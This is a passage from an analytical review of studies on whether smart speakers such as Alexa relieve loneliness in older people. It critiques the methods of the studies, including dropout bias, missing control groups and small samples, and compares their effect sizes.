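Dropout distorts later measurements of attachment because people who stop using the device are no longer counted. Suppose 100 people receive a speaker and 20 of them soon regard it as company. A year later, 5 of those 20 still use it but no longer feel that way, and 40 of the other 80 have stopped using theirs. In a survey of the 60 remaining users, 15 would regard the speaker as company. The share of attached users would have risen from 20% to 25%, although the number of attached people had fallen by a quarter.

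Among the same 60 people questioned at both times, the rate of attachment fell from 33% to 25%. But this comparison still exaggerates how common attachment was among everyone who received a speaker, because it leaves out those who stopped using it. Researchers would have to keep questioning those people, who have the least reason to reply. Early enthusiasm also inflates the first figure, while the loss of unattached users inflates the later one, so a steady rate may conceal a real decline.

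Research on newer systems can also miss people who lose interest and stop using them. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), the number of people who described their relationship with a chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217 out of 331, but all 331 had kept using chatbots.

Many owners stop using their speakers. For *Alexa is a Toy* (2020), Trajkova and Martin-Hammond held focus groups with 38 older people in a retirement community, nearly all of whom had owned an Echo for at least a year. Most had stopped using it, partly because they struggled to find valuable uses for it. Voit and colleagues' *It's Not a Romantic Relationship* (2020), a collection of stories about adopting and abandoning speakers, also includes people who gave theirs up. Chang's participants and these former users may have started with similar speakers and expectations, and interviews with either group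 alone would give a misleading idea of how ownership usually turns out.

### Company from something that isn't a person

Some users describe the speaker as company while insisting that it is a machine. A 75-year-old woman in the study by Pradhan and colleagues called Alexa "a phantom friend" and someone to talk to, but said it was not a real person. She sometimes imagined the faces of relatives she missed behind the voice. She also liked to say the Lord's Prayer with it, because she forgot the words and preferred to pray with someone. Another participant said talking to Alexa felt like talking to a person, but added that she wasn't crazy and knew it was not one. She lived with her son, so this impression isn't limited to people who live alone.

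These remarks are compatible, since a film can frighten people who know that the monster is an actor. The feeling may also meet a specific need. One sociable participant said goodnight to her neighbours in the lobby every evening, but she still liked hearing it from Alexa once she was in her pyjamas, because after a long marriage she missed such small things.

Kahn and colleagues had earlier suggested that people put robots in a category of their own, between human and object. Pradhan and colleagues think that people instead move back and forth between the two. A 71-year-old woman said that the Echo was just an object when it sat silently, but that she could think of it as a person when it answered her. She also refused to classify it, saying "I think of it as that's Alexa", which fits the earlier theory better. If she does switch, her answer to a question about friendship could depend on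 whether she was picturing the silent device or their last exchange.

The words people use for the device don't reliably show whether they see it as a friend. The woman with the phantom friend said "her" to a visitor because saying "Alexa" would have activated the speaker. At other times she called the device "it" while describing how its morning greeting made her laugh.

All 13 people studied by Tang and colleagues described their voice assistant mainly as a helpful tool, though 11 appreciated small touches such as jokes, music or a voice that broke the silence. One liked to come in, say hello to the speaker and hear it say good morning, and called these exchanges "signs of life". Twelve said that their sense of social connection had not changed.

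### What breaks the impression

Command-based assistants could remind users in several ways that they were talking to a machine, including by repeating themselves. A participant in the study by Tang and colleagues had hoped Alexa would feel more like a person but found that it was "definitely AI". She found the sameness of its replies "kind of demotivating", and it read her the financial news even after she had asked it not to.

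Alexa also failed to keep track of the conversation. One person received a friendly greeting and wanted to go on talking, "but she's gone". Senette observed the same problem when the woman with Down syndrome asked what was on television and then why a certain programme wasn't listed. Alexa often replied that it didn't understand the second question. Having to repeat the wake word made longer exchanges even harder.

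These failures did not trouble her at first, when she mostly gave single commands, but they frustrated her once she was confident enough to try a conversation. As users grow more attached, they may therefore run into limits that casual users never meet, and a study lasting only a few weeks could miss the disappointment.

Simple misunderstandings also spoil the effect. The need for exact phrasing frustrated eight of the 13 people in the eight-week study. One participant asked Alexa to spell "puree" and got "parade". She also lost a repeating alarm by telling Alexa to cancel it instead of saying "turn off". In *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022) studied such breakdowns in nine family households over five weeks. *Alexa, shut up!* (Strathmann, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), by members of the team behind the 128-parent survey, examines negative talk to assistants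 over two and a half years.

Errors do not always weaken the bond, though. One of the men in Shanghai was watching television when an actor said "I don't love you", and his speaker replied "That is heartbreaking", which he found funny. A mistake that sounds like a joke can make the device seem more alive, while a lost alarm just makes it seem faulty. Users who are already fond of the speaker are probably also more forgiving, and those who couldn't forgive its mistakes may have stopped using it before they could be interviewed.

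Conversational assistants avoid some of these failures. Users who grew less attached to the older Alexa because it couldn't follow a conversation might not have done so with Alexa+. They still might not have stayed attached for years, because people expect more of a better assistant.

### How common friendship talk is

Amazon reviews provide the largest collections of remarks about smart speakers. In *Alexa, My Love* (2018), Gao and colleagues found language about relationships in about 3.6% (roughly 2,000) of 55,502 Echo reviews. Pradhan and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which some reviewers called Alexa their "new best friend" or "bff".

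This percentage can't be read as the share of owners who see Alexa as a friend. Most owners never write a review, and those who do may be unusually delighted or annoyed. Reviews are meant to judge the product's quality, so reviewers who see Alexa as a friend may not mention it. If only 1% of owners saw Alexa as a friend, but they were 3.7 times as likely as other owners to post a review and always mentioned the friendship, they would write 3.6% of the reviews. The figure would also be 3.6% if 18% of owners saw Alexa as a friend and were no more likely than others to write a review, but only a fifth of their reviews mentioned the friendship.

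Some reviewers who call Alexa their new best friend are joking, and may say the same about other household products. Many people write their reviews within days of getting the device, so novelty affects reviews at least as much as it affects short studies.

*Alexa is my new BFF* (Purington et al., 2017) studied personification in reviews of an Alexa speaker. It counted reviewers as personifying the device if they used its name or a pronoun such as "she". Reviewers who described more sociable exchanges and those who lived with several people personified it more. The result for shared homes is surprising if people personify Alexa because they lack company, but it may arise because people who live together have to talk to each other about the speaker, and a name is convenient for that. "Alexa" is also the wake word, so using it need not show affection.

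Interview studies can't supply a rate either. Griffin and Powell list a South Korean study by Cha and colleagues (2019) in which 19% felt the speaker was a companion. The study had nine participants, all men who used their speakers heavily. No whole number of people out of nine comes to 19%, so the figure may be a share of comments instead of people.

In a larger survey, *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) questioned 500 users to find out whether measures of relationships between people also work for voice assistants. Users whose relationship with the assistant seemed more developed also trusted it more and saw it as more human. Such a survey can compare users with each other, but relationship development scores don't show how many people have befriended their speaker.

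Bitkom, a digital industry association, commissioned the best population survey, a representative telephone survey of 1,209 people aged 16 or over in Germany. *Knapp ein Fünftel kann sich Freundschaft zu KI-Sprachassistent vorstellen* (2025) reports that 18% could imagine forming a friendly bond with an AI voice assistant. The share was highest among people aged 30 to 49 (24%) and lowest among those aged 50 to 64 (11%), and it was 15% among people aged 65 or over.

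With a sample of this size, the overall figure should be accurate to within about two percentage points, but it measures openness to friendship among both owners and non-owners. Many who said yes may never have lived with a smart speaker, and some who have one may feel no friendship for it. Bitkom's *KI kommt in der Liebe an* (2026) comes closer to measuring actual feelings, although it is about chatbots such as ChatGPT. It reports that 26% of chatbot users sometimes experience the AI as a kind of digital attachment figure and 11% sometimes feel emotionally connected to it.

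## Loneliness before and after older people receive a smart speaker

Older people usually report feeling less lonely a few weeks or months after researchers give them a smart speaker. But the studies that found this had no group without a device, so they can't show that the speaker caused the change. A large randomised trial with such a group found no difference in loneliness, although it mainly tested a health program on a smart display. Other studies with comparison groups measured depression or distress rather than loneliness.

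### Four weeks with an Echo

Jones and colleagues recruited 16 people aged 77 to 96 who lived alone in an independent living facility in the American Midwest. The researchers set up an Echo in each apartment, showed the resident how to use it and provided a list of 100 commands. For the first four weeks, residents had to use the device at least five times a day, and those who fell short got reminders on days 7, 14 and 21. For the next four weeks, they could use it as much or as little as they liked. Residents averaged 18 interactions a day in the first month and 10 in the second.

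Average loneliness fell from 2.22 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5 (p = 0.01). That adds up to 1.84 points across the eight items, or about one point on each of two items. For example, a resident might go from 4 to 3 on lacking companionship and from 3 to 2 on having nobody to turn to, while the other six answers stay the same.

Most of the residents were not very lonely at the start, since their average score of 2.22 was well below the midpoint of 3. Jones and colleagues acknowledge they did not select people for loneliness and that a community residence offers many chances to meet other people.

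The second loneliness measurement came at the end of the compulsory month. The paper reports no score for week eight, which could have shown whether the improvement lasted after the reminders stopped and use fell by nearly half.

### Did greeting Alexa help?

Jones and colleagues also tested whether residents who treated Alexa more like a person became less lonely. They counted the four kinds of social remark in the logs, including greetings, and used these counts to predict how much each resident's loneliness fell. Their model included how often residents had used a computer and phone apps in the week before the study. Only greetings significantly predicted improvement. The researchers conclude that personifying the device has a "direct impact" on loneliness.

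A model with six predictors is too complex for 16 people. Six random predictors would be expected to account for about 40% of the differences in improvement. The coefficient for greetings, 1.08, is also suspiciously large. It means that one standard deviation more greetings went with 1.08 standard deviations more improvement. Standardised coefficients above 1 usually arise when predictors are strongly correlated. These probably were, because someone who says "good morning" to Alexa is also likely to ask how old it is. That makes their effects hard to separate, and one unusual resident could change the result.

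Another problem is that residents who were lonelier at the start greeted Alexa more. Each additional point of loneliness was associated with about 43 more greetings over the eight weeks. A resident one standard deviation lonelier than average would have greeted the device about 18 more times, or one extra greeting every three days. People with high starting scores also tend to improve more, partly because they have more room to improve and partly through regression to the mean. These two tendencies would produce a link between greetings and improvement even if greeting Alexa had no effect.

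That link would probably be small. The starting score correlated with the number of greetings at about 0.65, and figures from a later paper by the same team suggest that it correlated with improvement at about 0.3. Together, these would give a correlation of about 0.2 between greetings and improvement, too small to explain the whole result. But the researchers could have accounted for it by including starting loneliness in the model.

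The order of events is also unclear, because the greetings and the improvement happened over the same four weeks. More frequent visits from a daughter, for example, might have made a resident less lonely and put them in a better mood, so that they greeted Alexa more. The finding that lonelier residents greeted Alexa more is firmer, because the loneliness came before the greetings and the result would hold after a correction for testing four kinds of remark.

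### A second paper, probably about the same people

Three years later, Yan and colleagues reported almost the same result. Average loneliness among 15 older people fell from 2.20 to 1.98 in four weeks. These were probably 15 of the original 16 participants, so the study is probably not an independent replication.

Both papers describe people aged 77 to 96, with an average age of 85.2, who lived alone in the Midwest. Both used the same daily minimum, reminder days and eight-week schedule. The 2021 group had 11 women and five men, of whom 15 were white and one was Black. The 2024 group had 11 women and four men, all white. Removing one Black man from the first group would give the same counts as the second. If his loneliness score was about 2.5 before and 2.1 after, removing him would also explain the small differences in the average loneliness scores.

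Some details fit less well with the two papers sharing participants. The 2021 paper mentions one facility, while the 2024 paper says participants came from different cities. The ages also vary slightly less in the later paper, although removing one man without changing the average age should have made them vary slightly more. Yan and colleagues cite the earlier study but don't say whether the participants were the same. The overlap is therefore likely but unconfirmed, and it would be unwise to count the two papers as independent evidence.

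The later paper gives more detail about individual changes. The most improved person's loneliness score fell by one point, while at least one person's rose by 0.25 points, or two steps on the questionnaire. Without the most improved person, the average fall would have been about 0.18 points instead of 0.23. Because there were so few people, the true average effect of the four weeks could plausibly be a fall of anywhere from 0.04 to 0.42 points.

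Yan and colleagues examined whether people who used the device more also improved more. Time with the device correlated with improvement at 0.46, but the number of words spoken to it did not (−0.10). The first correlation is significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. A standard two-tailed test would give p = 0.08, and the true correlation could be from about −0.07 to 0.79.

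They then argue that talking to Alexa helped indirectly, because people who spoke more words spent more time with it, and those who spent more time improved more. But their correlations also imply that, among people who spent the same amount of time with the device, those who spoke more improved less, which they do not discuss. The positive effect (0.59) and the negative one (−0.69) nearly cancel out, which is why the number of words spoken had almost no overall link with improvement. These data support the conclusion that talking to Alexa helps people no better than they support the odd conclusion that it harms them.

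Use averaged only 49 minutes over the four weeks, or less than two minutes a day. If that figure is right, "prolonged interaction", which Yan and colleagues say reduces loneliness, is a poor description of what these people did. But the figure may leave out hours of music, in which case it doesn't show how long they had the device for company.

Any link between use and improvement is hard to interpret because people choose how much to use the device. Members of the same research group later studied 50 older people who lived alone and had chronic pain. *Evaluating Older Adults' Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions* (Shade, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that extraverts started their Alexa routines more often. Heavier users may therefore also make friends more easily, and they might have become less lonely without a speaker. The researchers randomly assigned participants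 to standard or personalised routines, which were designed to help with pain and loneliness, but everyone had a device and the paper reports only use and usability.

### Video against audio

*Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults through Different Modalities* (Jones, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared the Echo Show, which has a screen, with the Echo Dot, which has only a speaker, over 12 weeks. The 34 participants were aged 50 to 98 and lived alone in independent living facilities. Sixteen had a Show and 18 had a Dot. All agreed to use the device for at least 30 minutes a day and followed a daily routine that included greetings, music, jokes, a riddle, a guessing game, a five-minute meditation and calls to people they already knew.

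Average loneliness across both groups fell from 1.85 to 1.65 on the full UCLA scale, scored here from 1 to 4. On the usual range of 20 to 80, that is a fall from 37 to 33. The median fall was 0.45 with the video device and 0.15 with the audio device, or 9 and 3 points on the usual range. Perceived social support, meaning how much help and comfort people feel they could get from others, rose more in the video group.

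The researchers describe the design as cluster randomised. They assigned whole facilities to one device or the other so that neighbours would not compare different ones, but analysed the results as if they had assigned each person separately. This matters because people in the same building share staff, activities and neighbours. If one of the video facilities started a weekly film night during the study, everyone there might have become less lonely, and the change would have looked like an effect of the Echo Show. The researchers don't report how many facilities took part. If there were only two, nobody could separate the effect of the device from the effect of the building.

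Even without this problem, the difference in loneliness is only just significant. Recalculating the test from the published statistic gives p = 0.04, and a slight similarity between residents of the same facility would raise it above 0.05. For social support, the same recalculation gives p = 0.09, but the paper reports it as below 0.05, possibly because the researchers used a one-tailed test.

The averages are inconsistent too. The difference between the average loneliness scores before and after is a fall of 0.20, but the paper reports an average change of 0.27. For social support, the two figures are 0.21 and 0.46. The paper doesn't give separate starting scores for the two groups, so the video group may have been lonelier at the start and had more room to improve.

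### Were the calls responsible?

Calls to family and friends may plausibly explain the difference between the devices. Both groups had calls in their routine, but only people with an Echo Show could see the other person. A grandmother who watches her grandson open a present may feel more involved in his life than one who only hears about it. Social support also rose more among people with an Echo Show, which fits this explanation because it suggests that they felt closer to other people and not only to Alexa.

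Other results give this explanation less support. Across all 34 people, those whose social support rose more also tended to become less lonely (correlation −0.39), but this is partly because the video group did better on both measures. Within the video group, where the explanation predicts a clear link, the correlation was only −0.24. In the audio group it was −0.46. Neither was significant, but with 16 and 18 people in the groups, these figures are too imprecise to rule the explanation out.

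Jones and colleagues prefer a different explanation, based on a theory that people take in more when they both see and hear the material. The theory was developed for lessons, and it isn't obvious why understanding a riddle or a weather forecast better would make someone less lonely. The researchers also suggest, more plausibly, that facial expressions and body language create a stronger sense of another person's presence, though this would apply mainly to video calls.

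The logs could help settle the question because the team's software sorted each request into one of 12 categories, including phone calls. If people with the Echo Show hardly called anyone, calls could not explain their improvement. The paper reports that music was the most common activity, but it does not compare the number of calls between groups or test whether people who made more calls improved more.

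### A much larger fall in Kansas

The largest fall in loneliness was among people who rarely or never left home without help. For *The Impact of AI-Powered Alexa Assistant on Loneliness in Homebound Older Adults* (2025), Chen and Spaulding gave Echo Shows to 105 people who received home care in mostly rural parts of eastern Kansas. Participants averaged 73 years old and learned to use the devices to play music, set reminders, make calls and get the news. The researchers encouraged daily use but did not track it, for privacy reasons. After six months, the average score on the full UCLA loneliness scale fell from 47.3 to 36.5.

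The table puts the falls on a common footing. Cohen's d here uses the standard deviation of the starting scores.

| Study | People at the start | Time | Fall as a share of the scale's range | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, 2021 | 16 | 4 weeks | 6% | 0.55 |
| Yan and colleagues, 2024 (probably the same people) | 15 | 4 weeks | 6% | 0.51 |
| Jones and colleagues, 2024 | 34 | 12 weeks | 7% | 0.33 |
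| Chen and Spaulding, 2025 | 105 | 6 months | 18% | 0.91 |

The Kansas participants were much lonelier at the start, so they had more to gain, and a device that talks and makes calls may matter more to someone who can't go out. But the study had no control group, and Chen and Spaulding acknowledge that the season, more attention from caregivers or other social activities could have contributed. The season is a particular concern because the study ran from December to August, so everyone must have answered the first questionnaire in winter and the second in late spring or summer. Relatives and neighbours in rural Kansas may find it easier to visit in June than in January.

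Only 78 people (74%) answered the second questionnaire. Two had died, four could no longer complete it because of cognitive decline, and 21 had withdrawn. Those who dropped out had been about as lonely at the start as those who stayed, which is somewhat reassuring, but they may have fared differently afterwards. People who found the Echo useless may also have been more likely to withdraw.

The researchers also adjusted the result for age, sex, race and illnesses, and found a fall of 9.3 points. This adjustment can't replace a control group. Diabetes or old age may explain why one person is lonelier than another, but these hardly change in six months, so they can't explain why the same people became less lonely.

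The scores also became much less varied, with the standard deviation falling from 11.9 to 6.2. The Echo may have helped the loneliest people most. People may also have answered the second questionnaire more uniformly, perhaps because they had come to know the research assistants who visited to ask the questions.

### Five residents in their nineties and late eighties

Interviews can show how a speaker might make someone feel less lonely, but not how often it does. In *Like another human being in the room* (2024), Astell and Clayton describe five residents of supported housing in the UK, aged 87 to 95, who had a Google Home for eight weeks. A housing provider and a technology company started the project because they hoped voice technology could relieve loneliness. The house manager chose the participants. Three of the five said at the start that they felt lonely some or all of the time.

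Jack, 92, had recently moved in after his wife died. He found the evenings hardest, when the other residents went to their rooms after dinner. Eight weeks later, he was using the speaker for the morning news, help with crosswords and classical music until bedtime. He said he felt less lonely and that losing the device "would be like losing somebody in my flat".

Angela used the speaker only for music and said that it filled the gap between television programs. She later bought her own. Jean, a painter with limited mobility, also listened mainly to music and the radio. She liked that she could control the speaker from her patio, whereas she had to go inside to change the radio. She felt a presence in the room, but also said, "I always feel lonely, that is part of my personality."

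Astell and Clayton attribute the benefits to this sense of presence and to a sense of control. Residents often had to wait for relatives to call or visit, but they could hear a voice from the speaker whenever they wanted. A radio can also fill a silent room, but it does not respond to the listener. The sense of control might come from conversation or from easy access to music, and the two women who valued the speaker while lonely mostly described music.

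The paper reports how residents answered a single loneliness question before they received the speaker, but not afterwards. The evidence of improvement therefore comes from what residents told interviewers who were interested in whether the device had helped. Jack may well have found it comforting, but he was also recently bereaved and new to the building. Eight weeks of grieving and getting to know his neighbours could also have made him less lonely.

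Peter, the oldest at 95, did not feel lonely at the start. He read letters to a neighbour and enjoyed dinners with the other residents, yet he said the device was "becoming a friend". His case shows that people can grow attached to a speaker without being lonely, so attachment doesn't by itself mean that the speaker has relieved loneliness.

These five residents were more enthusiastic than the people Tang and colleagues studied, nearly all of whom felt no more socially connected after the same length of time. How the house manager chose the five may partly explain the difference.

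### Frequent and occasional users in South Korea

Park and Kim (2022) gave smart speakers to 291 older people who lived alone. *Using Smart Displays to Implement an eHealth System for Older Adults With* (Landucci, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results after two months. People who were lonelier at the start used the speaker more. Loneliness fell significantly among frequent users but not among occasional users, and depressive symptoms did not change significantly in either group.

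Kim gives a different account in *Can healthcare apps and smart speakers improve the health behavior and depression* (2023), writing that both loneliness and depression fell and that frequent and occasional users did not differ significantly. Both accounts of loneliness can be right. Suppose loneliness fell by 3 points among frequent users and by 2 among occasional users, and a group's fall had to exceed 2.5 points to be significant. Only the frequent users' fall would be significant, but the one-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The accounts of depression are harder to reconcile, unless the fall was significant only when the researchers combined the groups.

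The comparison does not show that frequent use relieves loneliness. Lonelier people used the speaker more, so the frequent users started with higher loneliness scores, which would be expected to fall more through regression to the mean.

A separate study by Kim had a better comparison. A public health centre in Seoul gave older people a health app and wearable devices such as an activity monitor, and some also received a smart speaker for conversation, music, quizzes and emergency calls. Kim compared 83 people with the speaker and 83 without it, matched on age and depression at the start.

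On a scale from 0 to 15, depression scores rose over about six months by 1.73 points in the group with the speaker and 0.83 points in the group without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.11), and Kim concludes that the speaker had no additional benefit. The study did not measure loneliness, so the speakers could have provided company without affecting depression.

The two groups differed in ways that could have hidden a benefit of the speakers. The health centre offered speakers to people who lived alone, had little social contact or were depressed, and some people in the other group had refused one. Even after matching, 66% of the speaker group lived alone, compared with 43% of the other group.

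Without a comparison group, Kim's results would have misleadingly suggested that a smart speaker makes older people more depressed. The scores of the group without speakers make it more likely that something else was responsible, such as the pandemic or the change from summer to winter. In Kansas, where the change was from winter to summer, scores improved.

### When the device replaced a phone call

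For *Feasibility and Usage of a Virtual Assistant Device in Cognitively Impaired Homebound*, Nunez, Patel and colleagues (2025) recruited 52 new Houston clients of Meals on Wheels, a charity that delivers food to people who have difficulty leaving home. All had some cognitive impairment. For the first six weeks, they received meals and two phone calls a week from staff, who asked about their health, mood and eating. For the next six weeks, they also had an Echo Show. In the final six weeks, the Echo asked the questions and the staff stopped calling.

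The study measured depression on a scale from 0 to 60, and 45 people provided enough data for the analysis:

| Time of measurement | Average depression score |
|---|---|
| At the start | 16.7 |
| After six weeks of meals and staff calls | 13.9 |
| After six weeks with the Echo as well | 9.2 |
| After six weeks with the Echo instead of staff calls | 12.8 |

Nunez and colleagues suggest that basic use of the Echo may have relieved depression. The fall from 13.9 to 9.2 fits that explanation, since the meals and calls continued as before, but it also fits a novelty effect or a delayed benefit from the meals. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the study can't separate these explanations.

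In the final stage, participants' depression scores rose by 3.6 points when the Echo took over the staff's questions, even though they still had the device and found it easier to get it to do what they wanted. Perhaps they missed the calls from staff, or perhaps the Echo had become less exciting. If the calls were the reason, a device that works well alongside human contact may be a poor substitute for it.

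Depression scores can't show how loneliness changed, because most of the questionnaire covers other symptoms and only one item is about feeling lonely. A widow's score might improve after six weeks of deliveries because she sleeps better and enjoys her meals more, even if she still misses her husband just as much.

### Randomised trials with a group that had no device

The largest trial with a no-device group took place in Wisconsin. Landucci and colleagues randomly assigned 269 people aged 60 or over to a smart display (a Google Nest Hub Max), a laptop or their usual medical care. All had chronic pain and at least three other long-term conditions. Both devices gave access to ElderTree, a program with lessons on pain, exercise videos and discussion groups.

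After eight months, changes in loneliness did not differ significantly between people with a device and people without one, or between smart display users and laptop users. The same was true of changes in pain and in psychosocial quality of life, which covered anxiety, depression and the ability to take part in social activities. The trial had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3 on its main outcomes, so it would probably have detected an effect on quality of life as large as the fall in loneliness in Kansas.

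This trial is the best evidence against a large general benefit, but it is not a clean test of whether a voice assistant relieves loneliness. The researchers designed it to test a pain program and did not select participants for loneliness. About 40% of them lived with other people. The researchers also combined the laptop and smart display groups when comparing them with usual care, which would dilute any benefit specific to a talking device.

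People with the smart display also rarely used ElderTree, averaging 19 days in the first four months and 10 in the last four. Some had trouble with the internet connection, and dictation worked so badly that they could hardly take part in the written discussions. These figures don't include ordinary uses of the display, such as music and news, so participants may have used the assistant more than ElderTree. One user was excited that the device talked back and knew their name. The trial can't show whether such moments would have helped lonelier people.

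Epocrates' *Smart speaker intervention improves mental health, diabetes control in older adults* (2026) describes a more recent trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 112 people aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes to a specially programmed smart speaker or usual care. After 12 weeks, those with the speaker scored 1.46 points lower than the other group on a 0-to-20 scale of mental distress (p = 0.02). Their blood sugar control, quality of life and self-care also improved compared with the usual-care group.

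Random assignment makes this trial better evidence of cause than the studies without control groups. But according to AJMC (2026), the speaker was programmed with a behavioural intervention model, so the comparison tests the program and the device together. Someone whose diabetes is under control may feel less distressed for that reason alone. Participants also knew whether they had a speaker, and those without one got nothing in its place. The result shows that a well-designed program on a smart speaker can improve mood, but it concerns distress rather than loneliness.

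An earlier trial summarised by Landucci and colleagues suggests that the content of such programs matters. All 34 participants had type 2 diabetes and used a smart speaker, and their average age was 55. Distress about diabetes fell more among those who received insulin instructions based on their own readings than among those who got only daily prompts to keep a log. Because both groups used a speaker, its voice alone can't explain the difference.

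### Other explanations for the improvement

Regression to the mean is probably not the main reason for the drops in loneliness in the Midwest and Kansas studies. The researchers recruited people who lived alone or rarely left home, regardless of their loneliness scores. Some may have volunteered during a lonely month, which would have a similar but weaker effect. Regression to the mean is more of a problem for comparisons within the studies, such as between people who often greeted Alexa and those who rarely did.

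Attention from researchers is a better explanation, at least for the smaller falls. Someone who spends most of the day alone may enjoy having a visitor who sets up a device, explains it and promises to come back. The change in the 2021 study amounted to one step on two questions, which a few friendly contacts could plausibly produce. Yan and colleagues say they tried to keep contact to a minimum, and only people who used the device too little got reminders. In Kansas, participants had home visits and technical support for six months, but it seems less likely that this alone lowered their scores by 11 points.

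Expectation could add to the measured drop in loneliness. People who are given a free device and know researchers hope it will help may give slightly more cheerful answers, out of politeness or because they believe it must be working. Chen and Spaulding tried to limit this by telling participants the study was about wellbeing in general. None of the studies in which loneliness fell had a control group that received a different gift and the same number of visits.

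Events outside the study, such as the change of season in Kansas, could also have reduced loneliness. The comparison of video and audio devices took place just after many American towns had relaxed their COVID-19 restrictions. As visits and shared meals resumed, residents might have become less lonely over those 12 weeks even without a device.

Music and activities are a different kind of explanation, because owning the speaker would then have caused the improvement. Someone with arthritis who can now ask for songs from her youth benefits even if she never thinks of Alexa as company. The daily routines in the 2024 study also included meditation, games and jokes, any of which might have improved people's mood. If the improvement comes from music and activities, an easy-to-use radio or a weekly quiz might help as much. Researchers could test this by giving one group a speaker that plays music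 on request but doesn't chat.

The speaker may also have reduced loneliness by making it easier to contact relatives, though the company would then have come from people. The Kansas participants learned to make calls on a device with a screen, and Chen and Spaulding list easier communication with family as one possible reason for the improvement. They didn't record how people used the Echo, so they can't tell whether participants who became less lonely had been talking to Alexa or to relatives.

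## What the reviews and pooled analyses add up to

Most reviews conclude that voice assistants can probably make older people less lonely. But the reviews draw mainly on uncontrolled studies, and combining these studies doesn't remove their weaknesses. The one analysis limited to randomised trials included only three trials that measured loneliness, too few to show whether such devices help.

### Counting studies and pooling effects

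The two main ways to combine studies' results are a vote count, which tallies the studies with favourable results, and a meta-analysis, which averages the sizes of the effects, usually giving larger studies more weight. A vote count treats a study of 11 people like one of 300 and doesn't show how large the benefit is. It can also miss a real benefit, because small studies often fail to reach statistical significance even when an intervention works.

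Neither method can make up for missing control groups. Suppose people given a speaker in winter score 4 points lower on a loneliness scale by summer, but would have scored 3 points lower without it. Five research teams each give speakers to 30 people and find the 4-point fall. A sixth team runs a trial with 300 people and gives speakers to half of them. If the standard deviation is 10 for both the scores and the changes, the results are:

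| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Vote count of all six studies | 5 of 6 significantly favourable (83%) |
| Pooled change in the five uncontrolled studies | fall of 4 points (95% interval 2.4 to 5.6) |
| Difference between the groups in the trial | 1 point (95% interval −1.3 to 3.3) |

The 95% interval is the range of possible true values that fit the data reasonably well. The true benefit here is 1 point, and only the trial's estimate is close to it. More uncontrolled studies would narrow the interval around 4 points without moving it towards 1.

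### Relationships with smart speakers in 30 papers

Griffin and Powell reviewed 30 papers, 14 of them longitudinal. The longitudinal studies lasted from three weeks to 18 months, and all followed people new to the devices. Reduced loneliness was the most common social benefit, appearing in 11 of the 30 papers.

Only some of those 11 papers tested whether loneliness fell. The 11 include interviews with 12 people who were good with technology, interviews with nine heavy users, and an analysis of online reviews. In such papers, reduced loneliness means that some users said the speaker helped. At least four of the 11 measured loneliness more than once: the two Midwestern studies (probably of the same participants), the South Korean study of 291 people, and a German study of 11 people. None of these four had a group without a speaker. Also, 11 out of 30 is not a success rate, because many of the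 other papers were about matters such as trust or satisfaction.

Griffin and Powell sort the relationships that users describe into a spectrum, from least to most parasocial:

| Relationship | How users see the speaker | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Useful, with little social or emotional contact | 6 |
| Quasi-other | A social presence that they know is artificial | 6 |
| Companion | Valued company, with no remark about its being artificial | more than 9 |
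| Friend | Company in a relationship that seems to go both ways | 9 |
| Lover | Something they love, platonically or romantically | 3 |

The last column counts papers rather than people, so one user who says "I love her" can be enough to add a paper to the bottom row. Some of the evidence for that row also looks like joking, such as an Amazon review saying that Alexa had removed the need to marry. Griffin and Powell's search required papers to mention companionship, socialising or something similar, so it would have missed many studies of people who use the speaker only for tasks such as setting timers. That may be why so few papers described the speaker as an assistant, which surprised Griffin and Powell.

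The categories can also be hard to apply. The woman who called Alexa "a phantom friend" but said it was not a real person could be classed as seeing it as a friend or as a quasi-other. Asking users whether they realise the device is a machine might also shift some of their answers from the companion category to the quasi-other category.

### From human-like design to a parasocial relationship

Griffin and Powell propose the ASAP Pathway (Anthropomorphic – Social Agent – Parasocial) to explain how these relationships form. A human-like name and voice lead users to see the speaker as somewhat human. They then treat it as a social agent, for example by thanking it. Because these one-sided exchanges are rewarding, users repeat them, and a relationship may develop. This relationship makes users less lonely and more inclined to keep using the device, which strengthens the relationship further.

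The pathway as a whole is untested. Griffin and Powell assembled it from earlier research, and none of the studies they reviewed set out to examine how such relationships form. The early steps have the best support. In the laboratory study with Alexa and a robot, for instance, participants rated devices with a human style of speech as more sociable. For the step from repeated exchanges to a relationship, Griffin and Powell rely partly on research about television and other media. They say it is unclear how one user comes to see the device as an assistant and another as a friend. The evidence that the relationship then reduces loneliness comes from interviews and uncontrolled studies.

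The review also separates user characteristics that researchers have linked to smart speaker relationships, such as loneliness, older age and extraversion, from those that Griffin and Powell only expect to matter, such as attachment style. They expect anxious people to form these relationships more readily and avoidant people less readily. The Würzburg results suggest the opposite, because the more attached students were more afraid of closeness and less trusting.

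Another difficulty is that the pathway treats loneliness as both a cause and an outcome. If people use the speaker because they are lonely, and using it makes them less lonely, they should then have less reason to use it. The pathway instead predicts that they will use it more, because people return to what they find rewarding. Researchers could test these predictions by measuring use and loneliness every week for several months.

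### Reviews that count favourable studies

The most quoted figure comes from *Voice assistants' influence on loneliness in older adults* (Castro Martínez, Hernández Encuentra and Pousada Fernández, 2024), which found that 11 of the 13 studies it reviewed, or almost 85%, reported favourable results. Most were quasi-experimental, meaning researchers tried an intervention without randomly assigning people to groups. Samples were small and mostly female, and few studies used standardised tests.

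The researchers urged caution in interpreting these findings because of the "limited number of studies and their methodological diversity", in a passage quoted in Advanced Science News' *Do voice assistants help alleviate loneliness?* (2024). *Technology that listens* (2024), from their university, UOC, was less cautious, reporting that 85% of the studies concluded that the devices "had made a direct contribution" to reducing loneliness. Studies without a suitable comparison group cannot establish that the devices caused the reduction.

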